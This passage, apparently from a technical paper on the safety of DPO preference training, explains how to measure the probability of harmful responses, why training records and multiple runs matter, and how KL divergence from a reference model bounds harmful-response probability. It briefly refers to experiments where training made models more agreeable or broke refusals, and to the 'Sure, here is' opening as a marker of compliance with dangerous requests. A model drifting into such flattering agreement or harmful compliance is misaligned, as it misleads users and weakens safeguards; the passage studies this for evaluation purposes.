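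A developer can directly compute the probability of a particular harmful response and compare it with its probability under the reference policy. Adding the probabilities for a list of distinct harmful responses gives only a lower bound on the total probability of harm, since no list is complete. The list should include rewordings, because training can shift their probabilities in the opposite direction from the original's. The probability of a short opening is often more informative than that of a full response. For example, the probability that a response to a dangerous request begins with "Sure, here is" covers every continuation of that phrase, though not all of these will be harmful.

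Developers making a claim about one released model should test that model, and other training runs add little. If they claim that a recipe produces safe models, they need several runs from the same starting checkpoint and should report the worst result as well as the average. Average scores have mostly been stable across seeds, but this is weak evidence about the probabilities of rare responses.

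Developers should also record the training path: the starting checkpoint and how they made it, the optimiser, β, the learning rate, the order of the data, the number of steps and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Without this record, nobody can tell whether a second run tests the same recipe. The path can also affect behaviour that the final scores don't measure. For example, Liu and colleagues' models that ended with similar preferences differed in how easily an instruction changed their answers.

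### Could pretraining and a close reference be enough?

The proofs allow far more policies than a DPO run is likely to reach. Pretraining has already made most gibberish very unlikely, training starts at the reference model, and developers often stop after one epoch. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues reported early signs that DPO generalises about as well as PPO, though they called for more study. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate improve together while the model is near the reference model. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, DPO on balanced labels left a model's existing preferences largely in place. Lambert acknowledges that such methods can over-optimise, but argues that developers can manage the tradeoff more easily by working at fixed KL distances.

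A limit on the KL divergence does restrict what can go wrong. Suppose a kind of harmful response has a total probability q under the reference and p under the trained policy. However the policy divides the rest of its probability, its KL divergence from the reference must be at least

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If q is one in a million, this gives the following limits:

| KL divergence from the reference | Highest possible probability of the harmful responses |
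|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 76% |

A divergence above 13.8 sets no limit. The DPO models that Song and colleagues trained on TL;DR had divergences of 45 and 69. The limits describe the worst case, and a policy normally moves away from the reference in many harmless ways at once. But developers usually report an average over prompts, so the divergence on a particular prompt can be much larger than the published figure.

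Pretraining did not prevent the failures in the agreement and refusal experiments, though their narrow data may have made failure more likely than in a typical run on varied prompts. Developers therefore have fairly good reason to rely on pretraining and the reference model for average quality on ordinary prompts, which they can also check easily by sampling. They have much less reason to rely on them to prevent rare harmful responses, whose probability can grow a thousandfold without visibly changing the loss or the average win rate.
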